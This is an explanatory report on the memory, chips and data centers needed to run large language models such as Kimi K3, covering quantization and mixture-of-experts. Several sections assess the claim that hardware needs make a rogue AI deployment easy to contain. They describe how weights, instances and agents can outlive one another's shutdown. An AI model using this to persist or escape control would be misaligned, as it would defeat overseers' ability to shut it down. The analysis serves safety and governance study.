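# The hardware needed to run frontier AI models, and its concentration in large data centers

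## What it takes to run a large AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, typically over weeks or months of computation on an enormous amount of text, and they stay fixed afterwards. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Every chatbot reply requires inference, and so does every step a model takes when it works as an AI agent on a longer task, such as fixing a program.

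The largest models need special hardware because all of their weights normally have to be in fast memory while they run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Kimi K3 is a convenient example because it is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. The makers of the leading closed models mostly don't publish such details, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) points out.

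Some researchers worry that AI systems could one day act outside human control. A common reply is that such a system would still need to run in a large data center that uses a lot of power. How reassuring this is depends on what the data center's chips do and how many of them a model needs.

### From the prompt to the answer

When a user asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, the model's weights are already in the chips' memory, because loading them for each request would take far too long. Software cuts the user's text (the prompt) into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and Kimi K3's has about 160,000.

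The first phase, prefill, runs the whole prompt through the model in one pass. The chips process all of the prompt's tokens in parallel, which gives them a lot of arithmetic to do at once, and arithmetic speed often limits this phase (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). At each of the model's many layers, the attention mechanism (the part that lets one token draw on earlier ones) computes two short lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the key to an index entry for the kind of information present at that token, while the value holds the information itself. The chips store these pairs in the KV cache so that they don't have to process the whole prompt again for each new word of the output.

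The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Each pass through the model gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks either the token with the highest score or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again. A 500-word summary might take 700 passes, which have to happen in order because each depends on the token before it. Reasoning models need many more passes because they write out a long train of thought before they answer.

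Decode is awkward for hardware because the chip's arithmetic units can hold only a tiny part of the model at a time, so the weights must be fetched from memory again for every token. Prefill reads the weights too, but shares that work across all the tokens in the prompt. The plain-words appendix to *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) explains, using a laptop as its example, that a pass that adds several tokens takes little longer than a pass that adds one, since the weights are read from memory once either way. The two phases differ so much that companies often run them on separate servers and send the KV cache from one to the other.

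### Memory speed, and why users share a model

A formula from Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows how lopsided decode is. For a model that fits on one chip and uses all of its weights for every token, and for short texts,

time per token = the larger of (*p* × *N* / *B*) and (2 × *N* × *b* / *C*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the number of bytes per parameter, *B* the memory speed in bytes per second, *b* the number of requests the chip serves at once, and *C* the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each request. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower one determines the total time.

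Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, which fill 140 GB at two bytes each. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, lists its current Rubin chip with 288 GB of memory, a memory speed of 19.2 TB per second and 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at this precision. Reading the weights once takes 7.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic to generate one token for one user takes 0.035 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units of this expensive chip would be idle more than 99% of the time.

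Batching solves this problem. The chip fetches each piece of the weights once and applies it to the next token of many different requests before moving on. In Erdil's formula, the time spent fetching weights equals the time spent on arithmetic at *b* = *pC* / 2*B*, which is about 208 requests for this model and chip. Up to that number, each user gets tokens as quickly as a lone user would (roughly 137 a second), while the chip time per token falls to about 1/200 of what a lone user would need. Beyond it, each added request slows the others without reducing the chip time per token, and Erdil recommends sending the extra requests to another set of chips. A company that loaded a separate set of weights for each customer could not batch requests across customers and would waste nearly all of its hardware's capacity.

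Large batches make decode economical, but in practice the KV cache limits batch size well before the formula does. Requests can share the weights, but each has its own cache, which takes up memory and which the chip has to reread for every token. *PipeMax* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, in which a batch of 512 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, needs about 133 GB of cache. The weights, at two bytes apiece, need only about 64 GB.

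The memory has to be both large and fast, so it is usually high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack memory chips and mount the stacks beside the processor, with a very wide connection between them. Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for the difference in speed. One stack of the current generation, HBM4, holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB per second, while a module of ordinary server memory holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB per second. The stack is about 32 times as fast, with three-quarters of the capacity. HBM is also expensive, and by their figures its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025.

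A model like Kimi K3 is too large for the eight stacks of memory on a Rubin chip. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, says available memory is the main technical constraint on running any large language model, because the weights, the data in process and the intermediate results must all fit into the memory of one or more chips. When a model is too large for one chip, engineers divide it among several. In one common arrangement, each chip computes its share of a layer, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. They repeat this exchange many times for every token.

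The links between chips matter as much as the memory. According to Ma and Patterson, before language models a data center usually ran inference on one chip, and only training needed a supercomputer. Now inference needs many chips too, and they exchange small, frequent messages, so the delay on each message matters more than the link's bandwidth. AI hardware makers therefore build two kinds of network. NVIDIA, for example, gives each Rubin chip 3 TB per second of bandwidth to its close neighbors, over a link called NVLink, and 0.45 TB per second to everything farther away.

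### Accelerators, servers, racks and data centers

The chips are called accelerators. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. Google makes its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Accelerators come in progressively larger assemblies. The table illustrates these with NVIDIA's current products, though the server it lists belongs to the generation before Rubin.

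| Unit | Example | Accelerators | High-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Rubin GPU | 1 | 288 GB |
| Server | DGX B300 | 8 | 2.3 TB |
| Rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB |
| Data center | 100-megawatt site with Rubin GPUs | about 40,000 | about 12,000 TB |

The DGX B300, a single server, is 44 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm deep, and its heavier version weighs 168 kg, according to NVIDIA's user guide. It draws 14.5 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric space heaters. NVIDIA's product page lists its memory as 2.1 TB instead of 2.3. The company does not explain the difference, but it is about the same as the difference between decimal terabytes and the binary terabytes that computer engineers sometimes use.

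A rack is a cabinet of linked machines. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) compares the Vera Rubin rack to a large refrigerator, and NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 of these racks a month. In older designs, fast links connect only the eight chips within a server. In Vera Rubin, they connect all 72 chips in the rack, so the chips can work almost as a single chip. Engineers call a group of chips linked this way a scale-up domain. Operators connect these domains through slower networks such as InfiniBand.

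A data center is a building or group of buildings that supplies racks with power, cooling and a network connection. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site has room for more than 550 Vera Rubin racks. The largest sites are bigger, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page compares their power use to that of small cities. NVIDIA and the manufacturer Foxconn also plan to sell a smaller unit, a container with seven racks, which NVIDIA estimates a customer could have running on a prepared site in as little as 14 days.

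### Weight file, instance and agent

People who discuss runaway AI often talk about a model "copying itself". This may mean any of three things, which need very different amounts of hardware.

A weight file stores a model, but it does nothing until a computer runs it. On Hugging Face, the weight file for Kimi K3 comes in 96 parts of about 17 GB each. Anyone with enough disk space and a good connection can copy it.

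An instance is a complete set of weights loaded into memory, together with the accelerators that run it. It costs more than a copy of the weight file. A company with heavy traffic runs many instances of the same model, perhaps in several countries, and all of them can start from copies of one file.

An agent is one running task with its own context, which consists of its starting instructions, what it has read and written so far, and the corresponding KV cache. Starting another agent on an instance with spare capacity takes only some memory for the cache and a share of the computing time, because the new agent uses the weights and chips already in place.

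Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. Beckmann and Butlin, who ask which part of such a system could count as a mind, distinguish the model, the physical instance and the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it takes part in a single conversation. They note that hardware and conversations do not correspond one to one. One GPU can process many conversations in parallel, and a server in New York can handle one message in a conversation and a server in Texas the next. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that users are talking to something that belongs to the conversation and should not be identified with the hardware.

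For containment, this means that stopping a model's weight file, running instance or agents does not necessarily stop the others. If someone deletes the weight file, an instance that has already loaded it keeps running. If someone switches off the instance, its agents stop, but the file is still on the disk. An agent that has lost its instance can resume on another one if a record of its work survives, because the new instance can read the record in a prefill pass and continue from there.

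### The containment claim

The specific worry is a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The claim that the need for hardware makes such a deployment fairly easy to contain rests on three premises.

1. **Capable models need large hardware.** A phone or a laptop will not do. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page by critics of the claim, grants this much about the present: the most powerful AIs that people use from their phones run in corporate data centers, and turning off the phone does not affect them.

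2. **Such hardware stands in few places.** *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites an estimate of only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts in the whole world in 2023. Epoch AI, which tracks sites through satellite images and permits, reckoned in September 2026 that the 86 in its database held about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, speak of an "inference chokepoint": each reasoning step of an agent at the frontier of capability has to pass through one of a small number of cloud providers. (They treat agents that run entirely on their operator's own machines as a separate case, and a much harder one to detect.)

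3. **People can watch those places and switch them off.** Anyone who wants to use AI chips must own them or rent them, so an owner can shut a user out, and a building's power supply has an off switch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes, as the optimistic scenario, a rogue AI that has spread only to a limited number of data centers "that are easily located and shut off". The same paper allows that finding one could prove effectively impossible. The critics at If Anyone Builds It object on other grounds: data centers earn money, and their owners do not like to turn them off.

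## How much memory the model's weights take

The containment claim begins with the size of the hardware, and the weights set a lower limit on that. Their size in memory follows from a short formula:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A developer fixes the number of parameters before training. The number of bits per parameter is a separate choice that can change later, and using fewer bits can shrink the same model by a factor of almost four. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits each, but the file Moonshot publishes is about 1.56 TB.

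### Sixteen bits, eight bits and four

The standard for training is 16 bits per parameter, according to CoreWeave's *Selecting an Instance*, and this takes 2 GB of memory per billion parameters. Eight bits take 1 GB and four bits take 0.5 GB. Reducing the number of bits is called quantization, and it makes the weights less precise. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 distinct values, while 8 bits can represent 256 and 4 bits only 16.

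The usual 4-bit format, FP4, has only sixteen values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Most weights in a large model are much smaller than 0.5 in magnitude, so FP4 alone would round nearly all of them to zero. Kimi K3 uses a format called MXFP4, which avoids this by storing a shared scale for each group of 32 weights. The scale is an extra 8-bit number that represents a power of two, and the chip multiplies all 32 values by that power.

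Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.09. With a scale of 1/64, the largest value the group can store is 6/64, or about 0.094. The software stores 0.09 as 6 and reads it back as 0.094. It stores 0.02 as 1.5 and reads it back as 0.023, while a weight of 0.003 becomes zero. This rounding is coarse, but many of the errors cancel because each step of the model's arithmetic adds up thousands of products.

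The scale is why MXFP4 costs slightly more than its name suggests. A group takes 32 × 4 bits for the weights and 8 for the scale, 136 bits in all, which comes to 4.25 bits per parameter. The overhead shows up in real files. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, itemizes a 511 GB file in which 23.6 billion one-byte scales take up nearly 5% of the space. (NVIDIA has a rival format, NVFP4, with groups of 16, so it costs about 4.5 bits.)

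Rounding the weights can lower a model's quality. CoreWeave calls the loss minor and often imperceptible, but gives no measurements. The loss is less of a concern for Kimi K3 because Moonshot trained the model to work with rounded weights. According to SemiAnalysis's *Kimi K3* page, this "quantization-aware" training began with supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from example answers. Rounding errors are present during this training, so the weights are adjusted to compensate for them. The 4-bit file that Moonshot tested and released is therefore the full model, and nobody needs a 5.6 TB version.

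### Why Kimi K3's file is 1.56 TB

At 4.25 bits per weight, the formula gives 2.8 trillion × 4.25 / 8 = 1.49 TB. The published file is about 70 GB larger because Moonshot did not quantize all the weights.

The chipmaker AMD (2026) added up the sizes of all 497,220 blocks of numbers in the model's file. The routed experts (sub-networks of which each token uses only a few) take 1,446.5 GB in MXFP4, including scales. The other parts, which Moonshot left at 16 bits, take about 114 GB. They include the attention layers, two experts that every token uses, the output layer and the part that processes images.

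The published dimensions of the model confirm this. Kimi K3 has 92 layers with 896 routed experts each, and every expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers. Together the experts contain 2.723 trillion parameters, which take 1,446.5 GB at 4.25 bits each, matching AMD's figure. The remaining 114 GB hold about 57 billion parameters at two bytes each. The model therefore has 2.78 trillion parameters in total, slightly fewer than the advertised 2.8 trillion.

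The unquantized 2% of the parameters take up 7% of the file. Quantizing them too would save about 84 GB, or 5% of the file, which helps explain why a developer might not do it.

In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. The counts match because Moonshot trained the existing model further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3". On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 56% to 61%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a command line, K3.1 Pro scores 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who had bought chips for Kimi K3 in July could run the better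 model in November without buying more. The same hardware can therefore run a more capable model even when the model's size doesn't change.

### From bytes to chips

The minimum number of chips needed to hold a model's weights is the size of the weights divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. This is only a starting point, because the chips also need room for the KV cache and other working data, and they mostly come in servers of eight.

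Rounding up to whole servers can greatly increase the number of chips needed. Eight B200s, NVIDIA chips from the generation before Rubin, have 1.54 TB of memory by CoreWeave's figures, about 20 GB too little for Kimi K3's weights. Nine chips could hold the weights, but the next size up is two servers. *Kimi K3 Is Here*, from the developers of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, therefore gives 16 B200s as the minimum. With the B300, a later version that has 288 GB per chip instead of 192, one server is enough.

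The table compares simple division with the setups in SGLang's *Kimi K3* guide. SGLang is another open-source program for running models.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips that hold the weights | SGLang's basic setup | Total memory of that setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 (four servers) | 2.6 TB |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 (two servers) | 2.3 TB |
| NVIDIA B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 (two servers) | 3.1 TB |
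| NVIDIA B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (one server) | 2.3 TB |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (one server) | 2.3 TB |

SGLang's developers also list 32-card setups for two generations of Huawei's Ascend chips, so a Chinese operator would not need American hardware. They had fully verified only two of their many configurations, both on eight B300s. The others, including the one for the H100, worked but had not yet gone through a final round of tests.

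The H100, which dates from 2022, cannot do arithmetic in 4-bit formats, but it can still run a model whose weights are stored at 4 bits. The software keeps the weights in memory at 4 bits and expands each piece to 16 bits just before using it. Older chips therefore get the full saving in memory, but not the faster arithmetic that newer chips get from 4-bit formats.

vLLM's developers write that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in one eight-chip B300 server. AMD's figures for its own MI355X, which has about the same memory, make the fit look less tight. Each of the eight chips holds 205 GB of weights. That is about 10 GB more than an even split, because every chip needs its own copy of certain small parts. With one task of a million tokens added, AMD estimates that 71% of the memory is in use. The two accounts are compatible. A server with 29% of its memory free has plenty of room for one long task,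 but a company that wants to serve many customers at once would find it cramped, and AMD's estimate leaves out several kinds of working memory. AMD also tested the server with much shorter texts, of up to 16,000 tokens, and makes no claims about speed.

Sixteen H200s are a tighter fit. One user found that the weights took up 103 GB of each chip's 141 GB and SGLang had about 8 GB per chip left for the KV cache. Starting the model took 13 minutes, mostly to load the weights. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* guide uses 32 H200s for one instance, which leaves more memory free. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, mainly for speed and capacity.

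Given these numbers, the containment claim's first premise needs qualifying. Kimi K3 needs large hardware, but the minimum is a single server. A company needs a data center to serve the model to a large number of users.

### DeepSeek V4, and what fits in a rack

DeepSeek's V4 models provide two more checks on the formula. The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4 Pro and 284 billion for V4 Flash, with the routed experts in FP4. At 4.25 bits for every parameter, the formula gives 850 GB and 151 GB. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports that the actual files are 865 GB and 160 GB. The formula's estimates are closer here than for Kimi K3, partly because DeepSeek keeps its attention layers at 8 bits, while Moonshot uses 16.

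Willison (2026) notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* that an August update to V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters and an 893 GB file. For this model the formula gives 903 GB, which is 10 GB too high, probably because the parameter count is rounded. Developers usually round to the nearest 0.1 trillion, which leaves an uncertainty of about 27 GB either way at this precision.

V4 Pro's 865 GB would fit in one server of eight H200s (1.13 TB) but not in one of eight H100s (640 GB). This assumes the software can handle the 4-bit file, which it sometimes can't on a new model's first day. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that V4 Pro at first ran on AMD's MI355X only in an 8-bit version, which by the formula takes about 1.6 TB. That version produced one or two tokens per second for each user. Within a month, AMD's engineers had the 4-bit version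 working and had raised the system's throughput more than a hundredfold, mostly by replacing slow stopgap code.

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, from September 2026, is an exception to the rule that all the weights have to be in fast memory. Besides a main network of 552 billion parameters, it has lookup tables with another 197 billion. The model uses the last two to four tokens to find the right row in a table, so it reads only a tiny part of the tables for each token. According to the vLLM guide, operators can move the tables to the server's ordinary memory without changing the output, and the guide's setups for NVIDIA's B200 and B300 then need only two chips. A model built this way needs less high-bandwidth memory than its total parameter count suggests.

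For models without such tables, the formula works at any size. The next table compares three sizes with the 20.7 TB of high-bandwidth memory in a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the same generation as the B300.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | MXFP4 (4.25 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 TB (10% of the rack) | 1 TB (5%) | 0.53 TB (3%) |
| 3 trillion | 6 TB (29%) | 3 TB (14%) | 1.6 TB (8%) |
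| 10 trillion | 20 TB (97%) | 10 TB (48%) | 5.3 TB (26%) |

A model more than three times the size of Kimi K3 would fit in one rack even at 16 bits, but with almost no memory left for anything except the weights. At 4.25 bits, about three-quarters of the memory would be free. CoreWeave lists about 10.3 trillion parameters as the largest model that this rack can run at 8 bits, which leaves half of the memory for everything except the weights. Its figure for the older GB200 rack, 13.8 trillion parameters in 13.8 TB, leaves none, so the two figures are not comparable.

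### How large are the closed models?

Outsiders can only estimate the sizes of the leading closed models. One way is to infer a model's size from its price and how fast it produces tokens. This requires guessing the chips, batch size and precision, so the estimate can easily be off by a factor of two.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead measures how many obscure facts a model can recall, as a guide to its size. Better training can teach a small model to reason like a larger one, but a model can't work out the year a little-known museum opened by reasoning. If it can recall the year, it must have stored it in its weights. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that recalls more facts should have more parameters.

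The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Some ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one related paper, system, institution or co-author. Six models of increasing size define the tiers: a question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Li then gave the test to 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

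accuracy = *α* × log₁₀(parameters) + *β*

Each tenfold increase in parameter count adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The same line gives an estimate of a closed model's parameter count from its accuracy.

Some evidence supports the method. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Newer models also recalled no more facts than older ones of the same size, which matters because people most want to measure the newest closed models. For models with many experts, accuracy tracked the total number of parameters, which determines memory, better than the number active for each token.

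A difference of one percentage point in accuracy changes the line's size estimate by about 16%, so the details of scoring matter a great deal. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread quickly online. Two other researchers reran the analysis and found that, although the scoring deducted points for wrong answers, the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This mostly helped small models, which guess wrongly more often, so it made the line flatter and raised the estimates for the largest models. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, for instance because several scientists had the same name.

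With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The researchers saw the new number as evidence of how unreliable the estimates were and warned against taking it as the model's true size. The paper's author accepted the criticism and listed ten combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion.

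The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and gives ranges:

| Model | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |

Even these ranges may be too narrow. Only two of the open models used for calibration have more than about a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest closed models rely on extrapolating beyond most of the data. The test also underestimates the size of models that decline to answer when unsure. It gives an estimate of 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals. The list also omits newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

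A rough estimate may be good enough to work out what hardware is needed. At the low end of the range of parameter counts for GPT-5.5, and at 4.25 bits per parameter, the weights would take about 0.8 TB, which fits in one server of eight H200s. At the high end and at 8 bits, they would take 15.1 TB, which fits in one GB300 rack. They would need a second rack only at the high end and at 16 bits.

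## Why mixture-of-experts models save computation but not memory

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which means it uses only a fraction of its parameters to process each token. It stores 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion, less than 4%, are active for any one token. In practice, all the parameters have to stay in fast memory rather than on disk, because each token uses a different set of them.

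### What happens in one layer

Each layer of a language model applies attention and then a feed-forward block, which transforms each token separately. In a conventional "dense" model, this block is one large network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer instead has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. All but one of Kimi K3's 93 layers are MoE layers, according to its Hugging Face page.

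By the time a token reaches the block, it is a list of 7,168 numbers. The layer then works in five steps:

1. The router, a very small network, gives each of the layer's 896 experts a score for this token.
2. It picks the 16 experts with the highest scores.
3. The chips send the token to wherever those 16 experts are stored. Kimi K3 first compresses the token to 3,584 numbers, which, as SemiAnalysis points out, lets it use twice as many experts per token as its predecessor without sending more data.
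4. Each chosen expert multiplies the token by its three grids of weights and produces a new list of 3,584 numbers.
5. The layer adds up the 16 results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers. It also adds the output of two shared experts, which process every token.

The router in the next layer makes a fresh choice. Over the whole model, a token passes through 1,472 of the 82,432 routed experts.

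At two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 2 × 104 billion = 208 billion operations. If every parameter took part, it would take 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as many. The saving is less than 56-fold, even though the router selects 1 expert in 56, because attention and the shared experts work on every token. The 16 selected experts per layer account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters.

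When serving a single user, a mixture-of-experts model also reads less data from memory. The chosen experts take up about 26 GB and the parts used for every token take up 114 GB, so the chips read roughly 140 GB per token, about an eleventh of the model. But the memory needed to hold the model does not shrink, because the experts a layer will need aren't known for certain until the previous layer has finished, and fetching them from disk then would cause a long wait.

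### How quickly a batch uses every expert

When chips serve a batch of requests, each request's next token has its own set of experts. If the router used all experts equally often and chose independently for each token, the chance that one token skips a particular expert would be 1 − 16/896, or 98.2%. All *B* tokens in a batch skip it with probability 0.982 to the power *B*, so the share of experts that the batch uses is

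share = 1 − (1 − 16/896)^*B*

The table applies this to Kimi K3, with the sizes of its experts and of its other parts. It leaves out the KV cache.

| Requests in the batch | Experts used per layer | Share of experts | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2% | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| 16 | 224 | 25% | 480 GB | 30 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 68% | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 99% | 1,550 GB | 6 GB |

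A batch of 64 requests cuts the weights read per token by a factor of 64 in a dense model, but only by a factor of about 8 in this mixture-of-experts model, because each new request brings in more experts whose weights must also be read.

The same formula applies to one user over time. The model would use about 99% of the experts in each layer at least once while generating a 256-token answer, or while processing a prompt of that length in a single prefill pass.

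In practice, routers choose some experts more often than others, so a batch has to be larger before it uses them all than it would if routing were even. *SlimWise* (2026) found that a batch of 64 used about 75% of a model's 60 GiB of experts, and that the largest batch tested used nearly all of them. *XShare* (2026) reports 62% for a batch of 32 and 95% for a batch of 64. These shares depend heavily on the model. For a model with 128 experts, of which each token uses 8, *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) calculates that just 16 tokens would together use 82 experts, or 64%.

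Using more experts also makes each step slower. *BASE* (2026) tested three model designs and found that decode time rose almost exactly linearly as the number of experts fetched per layer increased from 4 to 32.

### The qs inequality

Two researchers at AMD conclude that MoE models are often a poor choice for serving many users. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, compare an MoE model with a dense model of the same quality, using two numbers. The first, *s*, is the fraction of experts that each token uses. The second, *q*, is how many times larger than the MoE model's active part a dense model must be to match its quality. By their rule, the MoE model is at a disadvantage when

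*q* × *s* < 1

The rule follows from how much each model has to read. With a large batch, the MoE model reads all its experts at every step. Its active part is a fraction *s* of that amount, and a dense model of equal quality is *q* times the size of the active part, so the dense model reads *qs* times as much as the MoE model. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts, so *s* is 1/32. If *q* is 5, then *qs* is 0.16, and the dense model reads about a sixth as much.

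The paper describes two penalties. First, routing splits up the batch, so fewer tokens share each weight the chip reads. With 64 GPUs and contexts of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 has room for 244 requests, but an average expert receives fewer than 8 of their tokens per step. Second, idle experts take up memory that could hold KV cache. The dense model has room for 267 requests, and all of them share every weight.

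Here the first penalty is a factor of 32, while the second is a factor of only 1.13. On 32 GPUs, where memory is tighter, the second rises to 1.30.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena then estimate how much faster the dense equivalents of four MoE models would produce tokens on 64 GPUs at this context length, with *q* set to 5:

| MoE model | Experts used per token | *qs* | Speed of the dense equivalent |
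|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 0.16 | 4.5 times as fast |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 0.31 | 4.4 times as fast |
| Grok-1 | 2 of 8 | 1.25 | 1.6 times as fast |
| Switch-C | 1 of 2,048 | 0.002 | The MoE model does not fit |

The inequality is only a rough guide. Grok-1's *qs* is above 1, yet the dense model still has the advantage. Context length also affects the result. For DeepSeek-V3, the dense model's advantage is 2.1 times at 1,000 tokens, where it comes from the overhead of sending tokens between chips. The advantage peaks at 5.3 times at 16,000 tokens and disappears at 16 million, where the cache leaves room for only one request.

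The paper calculates all these speeds from a cost model and does not check them by running the models. The speeds also depend on *q*, which is hard to estimate precisely. The value of 5 is based on earlier comparisons, and the paper works through two of them, which use models with 350 million and 1.3 billion active parameters. It converts the difference in training results into a difference in size, using a scaling law in which quality improves very slowly with size. A 1% change in the ratio of the two results therefore changes *q* by about 14%.

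The comparison also seems to favor the dense models too much, because it treats *s* as the active share of the whole model and so ignores the parts that every token uses. For Kimi K3, this would make the dense equivalent a model of 250 billion parameters, whereas five times its actual active parameters is 520 billion. Even so, with a large batch, Kimi K3 would read more than five times as many parameters per step as the 520-billion-parameter dense model.

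At 4.25 bits per parameter, the 520-billion-parameter model would take 276 GB, and the chips would have to read all of it at every step. By the calculation behind the batch table, Kimi K3 reads less than that per step when it serves a small group of users, with up to six requests at a time, but it reads more with seven or more.

A 276 GB dense model would just fit in the memory of one B300 chip, while Kimi K3 needs six chips to hold its weights, so the difference also matters for containment. Developers choose MoE because it gives better quality for the same training computation, but the resulting model needs more memory than a dense model of the same quality. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena suggest training an MoE model first and then distilling it, which means training a dense model to imitate it. It is uncertain whether a dense model of 520 billion parameters could match Kimi K3, since *q*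 would have to stay near 5 for a model with 80 times as many active parameters as the larger of the paper's two examples.

### Why operators copy popular experts

An operator may need even more memory than one full set of experts takes, because some experts are much busier than others. Zhao, Cai and colleagues measured this imbalance in DeepSeek-R1 in *CRAFT* (2026). In one layer, the busiest expert received more than 27 times the average number of tokens, and the two busiest together handled about a fifth of the total. In another layer, the busiest received only about 2.5 times the average. When one chip has a very busy expert, the other chips finish early and wait.

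Operators can put experts that receive many tokens on the same chip as experts that receive few, but this doesn't help much when one or two experts process a large share of the tokens. They therefore put copies of the most heavily used experts on several chips and divide the tokens among the copies.

The most widely used method adds at least one expert copy per layer to every GPU. Zhao and colleagues tested it with Kimi K2, Moonshot's earlier trillion-parameter model, on 48 GPUs with little memory to spare. The copies reduced the space for KV cache by 75%, and the system could handle 46% less traffic than with no copies. Most of the copies were unnecessary, so the researchers' own method makes them only in the layers that benefit most, with 8 per GPU instead of 60. Those copies took 6% of the cache space, and the system could handle 14% more traffic than with no copies.

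Each Kimi K3 expert takes about 17.5 MB, so storing one extra expert per layer on each chip would add 1.6 GB per chip. That is negligible on a B300. On the sixteen H200s described earlier, it would use a fifth of the roughly 8 GB left on each chip for the KV cache.

Newer systems make temporary copies instead. *vExpert* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a complete spare set of experts in the server's ordinary memory and loads the busy ones onto the GPUs shortly before they are needed. On 64 H100s running DeepSeek-V3.1, this made the system up to 1.2 times as fast. *MoonEP* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a software library from Moonshot, chooses which experts to copy based on where the router is sending the current tokens. It recommends three or four spare slots per GPU for inference, which all the layers share. At Kimi K3's expert size, four slots would take about 70 MB.

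Moonshot also tries to prevent the imbalance during training. According to SemiAnalysis, after each batch the software adjusts the router's scores so that every expert would have received about the same number of tokens from that batch. This should make the even-routing assumption more realistic for Kimi K3 than for many other models, although users' requests can still send more tokens to some experts than to others.

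### Bringing in experts one layer at a time

A large batch may use nearly every expert in a layer, but the layers run one after another, so the experts in layer 40 are idle while layer 3 runs. *FluxMoE* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this idle time to free accelerator memory for the KV cache.

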